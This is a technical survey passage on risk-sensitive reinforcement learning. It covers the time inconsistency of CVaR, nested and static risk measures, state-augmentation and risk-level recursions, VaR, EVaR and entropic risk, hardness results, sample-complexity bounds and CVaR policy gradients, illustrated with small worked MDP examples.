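A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is also at least as good now. CVaR is not time-consistent, because the plan with action 1 scores higher in state 1 and the same in state 2, yet scores lower before the start. An agent that recalculates CVaR when it reaches state 1 will switch to action 1, and its policy will have a CVaR of 0 when it could have had 3.33.

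Researchers have tried to restore the recursion by changing the objective, by adding the reward so far to the state, and by adding a changing risk level to the state.

### Nested risk measures

The CVaR in the table's first row is a static risk measure, because it applies once to the total return of the episode. A nested risk measure, as mentioned earlier, applies afresh at every step. For costs $Z_1, \dots, Z_H$ it has the form

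$$Z_1 + \rho_1\Big(Z_2 + \rho_2\big(Z_3 + \cdots + \rho_{H-1}(Z_H)\cdots\big)\Big).$$

There is little choice about this form for anyone who insists on time consistency. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, consider measures that score zero costs as zero, never fall when costs rise, and count a cost already known at face value. An earlier theorem shows that any such measure must be nested if it is time-consistent. Ruszczyński and Zhang use Markov risk measures, where the one-step measure $\sigma$ depends only on the current state and the probabilities of the next. The Bellman equation then holds with $\sigma$ in place of the expectation:

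$$V_t(s) = \min_a \big\{ c(s,a) + \sigma\big(V_{t+1}(s')\big) \big\}.$$

Some best policy then depends only on the current state and the step, as it does for the average.

In the two-state MDP, nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$ gives a value of 20 to state 1, where action 1 is best, and 10 to state 2. The CVaR of those two values is $(5 + 5)/0.75 = 13.33$. The plan no longer changes when the agent reaches a state, but 13.33 is hard to interpret, since the worst three quarters of episodes under this policy have an average return of 0.

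Nesting can be less cautious than a single CVaR. In the earlier example with two models, the static adversary can cut the probability of state 1 by a third and then double the probability of losing 50 there, while the nested adversary can't raise any transition probability by more than a third.

Over long episodes, nesting is more often too cautious, as with the two brakes, and the gap between nested and static risk widens with the number of steps. Suppose a delivery robot works ten independent shifts and drops one parcel in a shift with probability 0.1, so it drops one parcel per episode on average. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the static CVaR is about 2.4 parcels, but the nested CVaR is 5, because each shift adds 0.5. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 episodes have five or more drops. Over 100 shifts, the static CVaR is about 14 and the nested CVaR is 50. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement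 Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* also notes that nested risk can be too risky in some cases and too conservative in others, and leaves the choice between static and nested risk to the user.

Nested measures are also awkward to learn from data. An average can be estimated from single observed transitions, but most risk measures can't, because they aren't linear in the probabilities. Ruszczyński and Zhang address this with a "mini-batch" measure, which is the expected result of drawing $N$ possible next states and applying a risk measure to their values. If that risk measure is the worst case, the mini-batch measure is the expected value of the worst of $N$ draws. For action 1 with $N = 2$, both draws are wins with probability 0.36, so the score is $0.36 \times 100 - 0.64 \times 50 = 4$, and action 1 is better than action 2. With $N = 3$, the score is −17.6, and action 2 is better.

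The expected worst of $N$ draws is a spectral measure with weights $\phi(u) = N(1-u)^{N-1}$, so it is coherent, and each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. But the algorithm needs several next states sampled from the same state and action, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a real robot, because the robot can't return to exactly the same state. Caution also compounds over steps in the theory, since Ruszczyński and Zhang's bound on the method's losses during learning contains the factor $N^{H-1}$, which exceeds 500,000 for $N = 2$ and $H = 20$ steps.

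Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that neither static nor nested measures suit an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. A static measure ignores observations after its end date, and without an end date the agent would need unlimited memory. This objection is fair, but their case against nested measures is weaker. They argue that time consistency prevents later observations from changing how risky one outcome is compared with another. However, the plain average is nested and time-consistent, and a driver who minimises average travel time will still change route on hearing that a road has closed. Time consistency only rules out preferring one plan now when another would be at least as good whatever the news.

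### The same measure at every step of distributional learning

Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of the future return for each action, not just its mean. This suggests making a policy cautious by choosing, in every state, the action whose predicted distribution has the best CVaR at a fixed $\alpha$. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) reports Lim and Malik's 2022 finding that the resulting policy is optimal for neither the static nor the nested objective.

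The two-state MDP shows why if we add an option to decline the game for a guaranteed reward of 2. At $\alpha = 0.75$, an agent that uses this rule will take action 1 if it reaches state 1. Its predicted distribution for playing therefore includes action 1 and has a CVaR of 0, so the agent declines, which scores 2 on both static and nested CVaR. The policy that maximises static CVaR would instead play and take action 2, for a score of 3.33, and the one that maximises nested CVaR would play and take action 1, for a nested score of 13.33.

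The rule fails because it chooses the later action as if the episode began in state 1, but judges the earlier choice by the full distribution that results. It therefore matches neither a static planner, which would choose the later action differently, nor a nested planner, which would judge the earlier choice differently. *A Reductions Approach* adds that learning with this rule can diverge in some MDPs, because no Bellman equation corresponds to it.

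### Adding the reward so far to the state

An exact method for static CVaR starts from the threshold formula. With $b$ for the threshold, since $s$ now stands for a state, the best CVaR of the return $R$ is

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_\pi) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E\big[\max(b - R_\pi, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The policy and the threshold $b$ are both chosen to maximise the score, so the planner can choose them in either order. For a fixed $b$, the planner has to minimise the average shortfall below $b$, which dynamic programming can do. The shortfall depends on the total return, so the best action can depend on the reward already collected. The planner tracks this by adding to the state the amount still needed to reach the threshold, which starts at $b$ and falls by each reward received. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using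 a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, credit the method to Bäuerle and Ott (2011).

For the two-state MDP at $\alpha = 0.75$, the search over thresholds looks like this:

| Threshold b | Better action in state 1 | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 50 | 1 | 40 | −3.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 75 | 0 |

Action 2 gives the best score, 3.33, which matches the earlier calculation. The agent also keeps to this plan when it reaches state 1. It still needs 10 there, and its expected shortfall is 24 with action 1 and 10 with action 2. CVaR is still time-inconsistent, but the agent no longer recalculates it. Instead, it minimises the shortfall below a threshold that it fixed before the start.

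A fixed threshold can make an agent gamble when it is far behind, which a designer may not expect. Suppose the agent aims for 10 but loses 30 on the way to state 1 and now needs 40. Its expected shortfall is 40 with action 2 and $0.4 \times 90 = 36$ with action 1, so it chooses action 1. Every unit of loss below the threshold counts the same, so the agent will risk a larger loss for a chance to catch up. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the losses are, and it is a poor rule for a robot that has already injured someone.

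The main drawback of the method is the size of the new state space. If each of 20 steps gives one of three rewards, the total can take up to 231 values. With a discount factor, the order of the rewards also matters, and the total can take about 3.5 billion values. Planners therefore treat the amount still needed as a continuous variable and approximate it.

The method extends well beyond CVaR. *A Reductions Approach* proves that it works for every optimized certainty equivalent. For returns, these measures have the form

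$$\max_b \big\{ b + E[u(R - b)] \big\},$$

and the planner gives no reward until the last step, when it pays $u$ of the final surplus or shortfall. For some starting value of $b$, the policy with the best average in this enlarged MDP is also the best for the original risk measure, even among policies that use the whole history. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore do the work. The enlarged MDP is also no harder to simulate, because the amount still needed changes by simple subtraction and the algorithm doesn't have to learn how it behaves.

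Spectral measures need more than one threshold because each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, each with its own threshold. Moghimi and Ku combine them into a concave function $h$ of the return. The state contains the discounted reward so far and the current discount. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current $h$ and using a formula to update $h$ from that policy's distribution of returns.

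They prove that the score of the best policies doesn't fall from one round to the next, but it may stop rising before it reaches the optimum. This happens in the two-state MDP with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$ as the spectral measure. If the search starts with action 1, the threshold that fits this policy is 100. The best policy for that threshold is action 1 again, so the search stops at a CVaR of 0 and never finds the policy with a CVaR of 3.33. For CVaR, a planner can avoid this by trying many values of one threshold, as in the table, but trying many functions $h$ is much harder.

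### A reward at every step

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, an agent may act for hundreds of steps before it gets any signal about the shortfall. Muni and colleagues point out a worse problem when episodes never end. With no last step at which to give the reward, the Bellman update only multiplies the old values by the discount factor $\gamma$, so any bounded starting values shrink to zero, and an algorithm that starts from zeros stays there. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee avoids this by allowing only a narrow class of unbounded functions, which is hard to enforce in a neural network.

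Muni and colleagues solve both problems by paying the agent, at each step, for the amount by which it reduces the current shortfall:

$$\tilde r = \max(b, 0) - \max(b - r, 0).$$

Suppose the agent needs 10 and receives rewards of 4, −3, 8 and 5, without discounting. The amount still needed goes from 10 to 6, 9, 1 and −4. The new rewards are 4, −3, 8 and 1, because only 1 of the last 5 was needed. They add up to 10, which is the starting shortfall of 10 minus the final shortfall of 0. The intermediate shortfalls cancel in every episode, and the starting shortfall is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. The value function is now bounded, and repeated Bellman updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

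The amount still needed remains continuous, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid. If the rewards are never positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant, rounding one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding the other way gives an upper bound. The policy computed with the lower bound has a true CVaR at least as high as that bound. With a grid spacing of $\Delta$, the lower bound is at most $\gamma\Delta / ((1-\gamma)\alpha)$ below the best CVaR. This guarantee can be loose when $\alpha$ is small. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it allows a gap of up to 1.9.

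Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a simulated robot receives a penalty of 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. With the amount still needed discretized into 5,000 values, one run gave a policy for every $\alpha$, since each $\alpha$ only changes the starting threshold. The robot switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route at an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.6. A version that learned from experience without knowing the transition probabilities reached nearly the same results. It used data efficiently because each observed transition can update the values for all 5,000 amounts at once. These tests used an MDP small enough to store in a table, so the advantage for neural networks is still a prediction.

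Muni and colleagues also describe two other Bellman operators from 2026. Kim and Min's operator keeps two functions, one for the tail's value and one for its probability, and covers only fixed-length episodes. The operator from Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz uses whole distributions and covers static risk measures more generally, but it still delays the reward until the end.

### Tracking a risk level

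Chow and colleagues' 2015 algorithm adds a risk level to the state instead of the reward so far. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it seemed easier to handle than a sum of rewards with no natural limits. The idea comes from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_q \sum_s q_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha q_s/p_s}(R \mid s), \qquad q_s \le \frac{p_s}{\alpha}.$$

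Here $p_s$ is the true probability of state $s$ and $q_s$ is the adversary's altered probability. When the adversary raises a state's probability, that state gets a higher risk level because the adversary has less of its budget left there. Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method by choosing the best action in each state for each risk level. Other researchers built on this method, and one group used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

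Hau and colleagues showed that this last step is wrong. At $\alpha = 0.5$ in the two-state MDP, the risk level in state 1 equals the altered probability of state 1, and the scores are:

| Altered probability of state 1 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of each policy is the lowest score in its column, which is −14 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The recursion instead takes the higher score in each row and then the lowest of those, which gives 4, a CVaR that no policy achieves.

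The real problem is a maximum over policies of a minimum over probabilities, so the designer commits to a policy and the adversary responds to it. The recursion exchanges the maximum and the minimum, so the adversary commits to its probabilities first and the policy takes the best action for those probabilities. Moving second is an advantage, so the recursion can overstate the CVaR but never understate it, and using a finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this.

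The recursion can also choose the wrong action. The two-state MDP doesn't show this, because both actions score 4 at the adversary's best choice, so Hau and colleagues add a third action and change the payoffs. In the new example, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the third action has a CVaR of 50. The recursion picks one of the other two and gives it a value of 100, but both have a true CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

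*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the error to how the recursion evaluates its own policy. At $\alpha = 0.5$ in the two-state MDP, that policy takes action 2 in state 1 at risk levels up to 0.6 and action 1 above that. (The actions tie at exactly 0.6, and this version of the policy takes action 2.) When the policy runs, the risk level on reaching state 1 is always 0.6, so it always takes action 2. The true worst case for action 2 is to reach state 1 with certainty, which gives 0. But the adversary in the recursion can't use that case, because it would raise the risk level to 1, where the policy switches to action 1 and averages 40. The recursion therefore rates the policy as safer than it is, because it accounts for a switch that never happens when the policy runs. The paper proves that the recursion evaluates a policy correctly only if the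 risk levels can be made consistent with the actions taken. This is always possible when the action doesn't depend on the risk level, so the recursion remains valid for scoring such policies.

The paper also proves that, in some MDPs, no single rule based on the state and the risk level is best for every starting $\alpha$. In the two-state MDP, for example, the best policy takes action 2 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and action 1 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The risk level in state 1 is 0.8 under both policies, so a single rule would have to take both actions at the same level. This removes much of the method's appeal, which was that one calculation would serve every $\alpha$. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each target level. Muni and colleagues' results suggest an alternative that needs less computation, since their table of values covers every starting threshold and therefore every $\alpha$.

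Moghimi and Ku still use risk levels, but only to describe how cautious a finished policy is at each stage. These levels don't necessarily explain the policy's actions. The best policy at $\alpha = 0.75$ takes action 2, even though its risk level in state 1 is 1, which normally means indifference to risk. An agent indifferent to risk would take action 1.

### Why the idea works for VaR and fails for EVaR

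For VaR, tracking a risk level does find the best policy. For returns, VaR is the highest target that the policy misses with probability at most $\alpha$. Hau and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\zeta} \min_s \mathrm{VaR}_{\zeta_s}(R \mid s), \qquad \sum_s p_s \zeta_s \le \alpha,$$

where $\zeta_s$ is the probability of a miss that the planner allows in state $s$. At $\alpha = 0.25$ in the two-state MDP, a target of 10 is possible with action 1. State 2 never misses it, and state 1 misses it with probability 0.4, for a total of 0.2. No higher target is possible, because state 2 would always miss it. The best VaR is therefore 10.

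The planner chooses both the actions and how to divide the permitted misses to raise the target, so the two maximizations can be exchanged without changing the result. With CVaR, the adversary divides the budget to lower the score. Hau and colleagues' method also corrects a confusion between the upper and lower quantiles in an earlier quantile method. The two quantiles differ when several values qualify, as with the median of a coin toss that pays 0 or 1.

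Ni and Lai's 2022 recursion for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed. In the two-state MDP with action 2 fixed, the return is 0 or 10 with equal chance. Let $\alpha = 0.75$. The recursion sets the risk levels with the CVaR rule, and since no level can exceed 1, the adversary can't multiply the probability of either state by more than 4/3. It can therefore raise the probability of the 0 only to 2/3, and the recursion gives 3.33. But EVaR limits the adversary's total KL divergence, not its largest multiplier, so the adversary can raise that probability to about 0.86, and the true EVaR is 1.40. As with CVaR, the error makes the policy look safer than it is.

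Hau and colleagues give a corrected formula. The KL divergence over a whole episode is the divergence in the choice of state plus the average divergence within the states, so the adversary can divide one divergence budget between them. The formula evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but using it to choose a policy again exchanges a maximum and a minimum, the same flaw as in the CVaR recursion.

### Entropic risk

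Entropic risk is both static and nested, so it avoids the choice between them. For returns, $e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)} = E[e^{-\beta R}]$. The tower property applies to the right-hand side because it is an ordinary expectation:

$$E\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] = E\Big[E\big[e^{-\beta R} \mid S\big]\Big] = E\Big[e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R \mid S)}\Big].$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $-\beta$ gives $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R) = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta\big(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R \mid S)\big)$. The entropic risk of the whole episode is the entropic risk of the states' own entropic risks, with the same $\beta$ at both levels. The mean and the worst case, which are its two limits, have the same property.

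In the two-state MDP with $\beta = 0.01$, action 1 has an entropic risk of 12.8 in state 1, compared with 0 for action 2. Before the start, the scores are 11.4 for action 1 and 4.9 for action 2. Action 1 is better at both times until $\beta$ reaches about 0.0156, after which action 2 is better at both.

Entropic risk is also an optimized certainty equivalent, so the method of adding the reward so far to the state works for it too, but is unnecessary. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards multiply the score of every available action by the same factor and can't change which is best. An agent that has lost 30 on the way to state 1 makes the same choice there as one that hasn't. This makes planning easy, but also means entropic risk can't represent a preference for more caution after a loss.

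Discounting complicates the recursion slightly. Since $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(\gamma R) = \gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\gamma\beta}(R)$, the planner has to multiply $\beta$ by the discount factor $\gamma$ at each step. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as the episode goes on, and its best action can depend on the time as well as the state, but the planner knows the value of $\beta$ at every step in advance.

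This recursion also provides a correct way to optimise EVaR, which for returns is

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\beta > 0} \Big\{ \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R) + \frac{\ln \alpha}{\beta} \Big\}.$$

Choosing the policy and choosing $\beta$ are both maximisations, so the planner can find the best entropic policy for each of many values of $\beta$ and keep the one with the highest total. In the two-state MDP at $\alpha = 0.75$, the search selects action 2 with a $\beta$ of about 0.18, for a total of 1.40.

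## Hard problems, scarce tail data and biased gradients

A correct recursion can still be too slow to use. Some risk-sensitive planning problems are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of well-known problems that have no known one. Learning a cautious policy is also difficult because the policy depends on outcomes that rarely happen, and the most common training method discards most of the episodes it collects.

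### Why a limit on variance is hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that maximising the mean reward under a limit on the reward's variance is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. The numbers 3, 5 and 8 can be split this way, but 3, 5 and 10 can't.

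The proof turns the puzzle into an MDP. Half of the episodes end immediately with a reward of 0. In the other half, the agent meets the numbers one at a time and chooses whether to add each one to its total reward or subtract it. The variance is zero only if these longer episodes always total 0 too, so the gains must exactly balance the losses. A planner that could determine whether zero variance is possible would therefore solve the puzzle. With 40 numbers, there are about a trillion ways to choose the signs. Letting the policy randomise doesn't help.

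The problem is easier when the rewards are small whole numbers, because the total so far then takes a manageable number of values and the planner can add it to the state. The variance of the total reward $W$ is $E[W^2] - (E[W])^2$, and the second term isn't linear in how often the policy visits each state. But $E[W]$ and $E[W^2]$ are each linear, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the possible means into narrow intervals and use linear programs to find the lowest $E[W^2]$ in each. This approximates the best trade-off between mean and variance. If the policy can see only the time and the current state, however, the problem stays NP-hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1.

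Besides making a policy hard to compute, a variance limit can make the agent throw away reward. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the agent can then accept or decline another 1. To get zero variance, it must accept after a 0 and decline after a 1, for a total of 1 every time. Always accepting gives a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse and is better half the time.

### One CVaR limit or many

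CVaR is easier to plan with, at least for a single quantity. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies reachability rewards, which depend only on the first target state an episode reaches, and mean payoff, which is the long-run average reward per step. For both, a planner can decide in polynomial time whether some policy meets limits on the mean, VaR and CVaR of one reward.

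For reachability, the planner tries each possible value of the VaR. The VaR must be the reward of one of the target states, so 100 target states require at most 100 linear programs. Each program sets how often the policy ends in each target state and adds up the rewards in the worst share $\alpha$.

The policy may have to randomise. Suppose action a always returns 5, and action b returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The designer wants a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at $\alpha = 0.05$. Action a's mean is too low, and action b's CVaR is 0. Choosing a three times out of four gives a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5, which meets both limits.

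With several rewards and a CVaR limit on each, the problem is NP-hard. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove this using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. They use CVaR limits to make a policy choose one of two options rather than mix them. At $\alpha = 0.2$, actions a and b above both have a CVaR of 5, but tossing a coin between them gives only 3.75, so a lower limit of 5 rules out any mixture. The proof builds one such choice for each variable and adds one more reward for each condition, so a policy that meets every limit also solves the 3-SAT problem.

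The difficulty depends on the number of limits. For any fixed number, reachability problems can still be solved in polynomial time, but the planner has to guess a VaR for each reward. With 100 target values, three limits give up to a million combinations and ten give up to $10^{20}$. A designer can put separate CVaR limits on collisions, delays and energy use, but exact planning could be too slow with a separate limit for each of 50 groups of residents. These are worst-case results, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer suggest that they may not prevent practical use. For mean payoffs with several limits, the policy may also need unlimited memory.

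The order of the layers in a joint specification also affects how hard the problem is. Limits on expected cost are easy to handle, however many there are, because each is linear in the visit frequencies. CVaR over people of their expected costs is also easy, because the threshold formula turns it into a few more linear constraints. Taking CVaR over episodes separately for each person gives the hard problem. Uncertain models also fall outside the easy case, because the same policy visits states with different frequencies under each model.

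### What is known about value-at-risk

Papers often describe VaR optimisation as NP-hard. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) cites a 2007 paper by Benati and Rizzi for this, but also lists that paper among studies of static problems. Benati and Rizzi's result concerns an investor dividing money among assets. In a one-step MDP with a finite list of actions, a planner can compute the VaR of each action and pick the best. The portfolio result therefore doesn't show that VaR optimisation is hard in MDPs, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that it isn't for a single reachability reward or mean payoff.

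For a total cost, though, VaR is hard for a different reason. Suppose a delivery robot has 60 minutes and passes a series of service points. It can stop at each one for some minutes to remove a small risk of a breakdown, which would make the delivery a day late. Keeping the VaR of the delivery time at or below 60 minutes means keeping the probability of being late at or below $\alpha$. The robot has to find the stops that remove the most risk in the time available, which is the NP-hard knapsack problem. As with variance, the difficulty largely disappears if the times are small whole numbers, because the planner can then include the time used in the state.

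Xia and Pan's algorithm works on an enlarged state of this kind. It takes the VaR of the current policy as a target and searches for the policy with the lowest probability of a return at or below that target. If that probability is below $\alpha$, the new policy has a higher VaR, and the search continues from that policy.

In the earlier two-state MDP with $\alpha = 0.25$, state 2 returns 10, and in state 1 the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns −50 or 100. The algorithm starts with the policy that chooses the certain 0, which has a VaR of 0. Switching to the gamble lowers the probability of returning 0 or less to 0.2, which is below $\alpha$, so the algorithm switches and the VaR rises to 10. No policy has a probability below 0.25 of returning 10 or less, so the search stops at the optimum.

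### How few episodes reach the tail

At $\alpha = 0.01$, a thousand episodes contain ten that inform the tail. To see what this does to precision, suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the designer already knows the VaR. By the threshold formula, CVaR is the VaR plus the average overshoot divided by $\alpha$. The overshoot is above zero in at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes, so its variance is at most $\alpha$. With $n$ episodes, the standard error of the CVaR is then at most

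$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}.$$

The bound is the same as for a plain average of $\alpha n$ episodes. With a thousand episodes, it is 0.03 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The latter is about a third of the range of costs, and reducing it to 0.03 at the same $\alpha$ takes 100,000 episodes.

When the cases are people, protecting smaller groups requires more data. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.05 extends CVaR's guarantee to groups a tenth of the size, but the designer needs data from ten times as many people for the same precision.

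VaR and EVaR have other problems with small samples. Policy B, which costs 20 in one case out of ten, has a VaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.1$. But the estimate jumps to 20 whenever more than a tenth of the sampled episodes have accidents, which happens in nearly half of large samples. More data doesn't help, because the true accident probability is exactly $\alpha$.

EVaR is sensitive to accidents that the sample may not contain. Suppose each episode has a one in a thousand chance of an accident with a loss of 20, and no loss otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the true CVaR is 0.1 and the true EVaR is about 6.5. A sample of a thousand episodes has no accident 37% of the time. Both estimates are then 0, which understates CVaR by only 0.1 but EVaR by about 6.5, or about a third of the loss from an accident.

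### Bounds for learning with static risk

To learn a policy, an algorithm has to estimate the transition probabilities well enough to compare many policies at once. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) bounds the number of samples this takes when the risk measure applies once to the total cost. The bound assumes a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, a horizon of $T$ steps, a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action.

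Their general result covers measures of the form $\min_\theta E[f_\theta(Z)]$, where $f_\theta$ changes by at most $L$ when the cost changes by 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best needs at most about

$$\frac{S A\, T^4 L^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For the mean, $L = 1$, and the bound matches the best possible result for ordinary reinforcement learning. For CVaR, $f_\theta(z) = \theta + \max(z-\theta,0)/\alpha$, whose slope is at most $1/\alpha$, so the bound grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. With 20 steps and an error of 1 in the total cost, it is of the order of 160,000 samples for each state and action when $\alpha = 1$, 16 million when $\alpha = 0.1$, and 1.6 billion when $\alpha = 0.01$.

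These are upper bounds on what an algorithm needs, and the calculation for a fixed policy suggests that part of the second factor of $1/\alpha$ may be an artifact of the proof. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible running totals, because the algorithm doesn't have to learn how the total changes.

Chávez and Li also study measures that let an adversary alter the probabilities within a given divergence of the original distribution. Their results cover Kullback-Leibler divergence, which defines EVaR, but the bounds no longer always scale as $1/\epsilon^2$. For some divergences, they show that learning becomes statistically intractable. This happens when making a rare outcome vastly more likely increases the divergence too little. The adversary can then move a fixed amount of probability to an outcome so rare that no realistic sample would contain it.

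### Bounds for learning with nested risk

In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) ask the same question for risk measures reapplied at every step. They also assume a simulator and finitely many states and actions, but the rewards continue forever, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The effective horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

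For nested CVaR, their algorithm needs at most about $SA\,H^6/(\epsilon^2\alpha^2)$ samples. An earlier analysis designed for CVaR alone has $H^4$ in place of $H^6$, so its bound is 10,000 times smaller when the horizon $H$ is 100 steps. But the newer algorithm covers a whole family of risk measures.

Mortensen and Talebi also give a lower bound of about $SA\,H^2/(\epsilon^2\alpha^2)$, which would mean that no algorithm can avoid the factor of $1/\alpha^2$. This is hard to reconcile with the simpler calculation above. The error in CVaR shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ in a single step, and with discounting, such errors grow by at most a factor of $H$, whatever $\alpha$ is. For a fixed $\gamma$, the number of samples needed should then grow only as $1/\alpha$, as it does in an earlier lower bound that they cite. The claim that $1/\alpha^2$ is unavoidable needs independent confirmation.

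The entropic measure is the easiest to plan with, but it can require far more data. Its bound contains the factor $(e^{\beta H} - 1)^2$, where $H$ is the effective horizon. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 41 for a horizon of 20 steps and about 485 million for 100. Earlier work proved a lower bound that is also exponential in the horizon, so a better algorithm can't remove this exponential growth. A designer can avoid it by choosing a smaller $\beta$ for longer tasks, but this makes the policy less cautious about each step.

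Nobody can learn the worst case from samples alone. Mortensen and Talebi prove this using two versions of an MDP, one where an action always leads to a good state and one where it does so with probability slightly below 1. The two versions have very different worst-case values, but their data look the same. If the bad transition has a probability of one in a million, an algorithm that must be right 95% of the time on both versions needs at least 2.3 million samples of that action. This number grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The same argument applies when the risk measure is static.

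### The gradient of CVaR

Most deep reinforcement learning doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in whatever direction improves the score. For CVaR, the direction comes from the threshold formula, which minimises $s + E[\max(Z_\theta - s, 0)]/\alpha$ over the threshold $s$. The best threshold is the VaR, and at a minimum a small change in $s$ has no first-order effect. We can therefore hold $s$ at the VaR while differentiating with respect to $\theta$. The parameters affect the expectation only through the probability of each episode. Since the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

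$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha} E\Big[ \max(Z_\theta - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha, 0) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid X_t) \Big].$$

The transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$, so the algorithm needs only the costs and its own action probabilities. It then updates $\theta$ against the gradient, which makes the actions in high-cost episodes less likely.

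Every episode whose cost is at or below the VaR has a weight of zero. At $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 contribute to the update, and the rest are used only to estimate the VaR. Subtracting a constant from the overshoots, a standard way to reduce noise, gives the low-cost episodes negative weights, so the policy moves towards their actions. The average gradient stays the same.

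The estimate is also biased, because the algorithm usually takes the VaR from the same batch. Consider policy B at $\alpha = 0.2$, and let $\theta$ be the probability of an accident. The CVaR is $20\theta/0.2$, so the true gradient is 100. In a batch of ten episodes, one accident gives an estimate of 100 and two give 200. With three or more, the estimated VaR jumps to 20 and no episode exceeds it, so the estimate is 0 and the batches with the most accidents don't discourage accidents at all. The estimate averages about 77 over all possible batches of ten, and 99.8 over batches of 100.

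Larger batches remove this bias, but averaging many small batches doesn't. A threshold that the algorithm learns slowly over many batches also removes it, as in the Lagrangian method described earlier. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) analyses the bias and proves that training converges to a local optimum. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also prove local convergence for their constrained version.

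A local optimum can be a poor policy. In the two-state MDP at $\alpha = 0.75$, let the policy choose the gamble in state 1 with probability $x$. The best CVaR is 3.33, at $x = 0$. As $x$ rises, the CVaR falls to −4.44 at $x = 5/6$, then climbs to 0 at $x = 1$. A policy that starts with $x = 0.9$ will therefore learn to gamble every time. This happens even with an exact gradient, so neither larger batches nor more data would help.

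### The same method for every coherent measure

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, extend the method using the dual representation. For a policy that gives outcome $i$ a probability $p_\theta(i)$, let $q^*$ be the adversary's worst altered probabilities. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(Z_\theta) = \sum_i q^*_i\,(Z_i - \lambda^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(i),$$

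where $\lambda^*$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the altered probabilities add up to 1. There is an extra term if the adversary's other constraints depend on $p_\theta$. For CVaR there is no extra term, $\lambda^*$ is the VaR, and $q^*$ multiplies the probability of each outcome beyond it by $1/\alpha$, which gives back the earlier formula.

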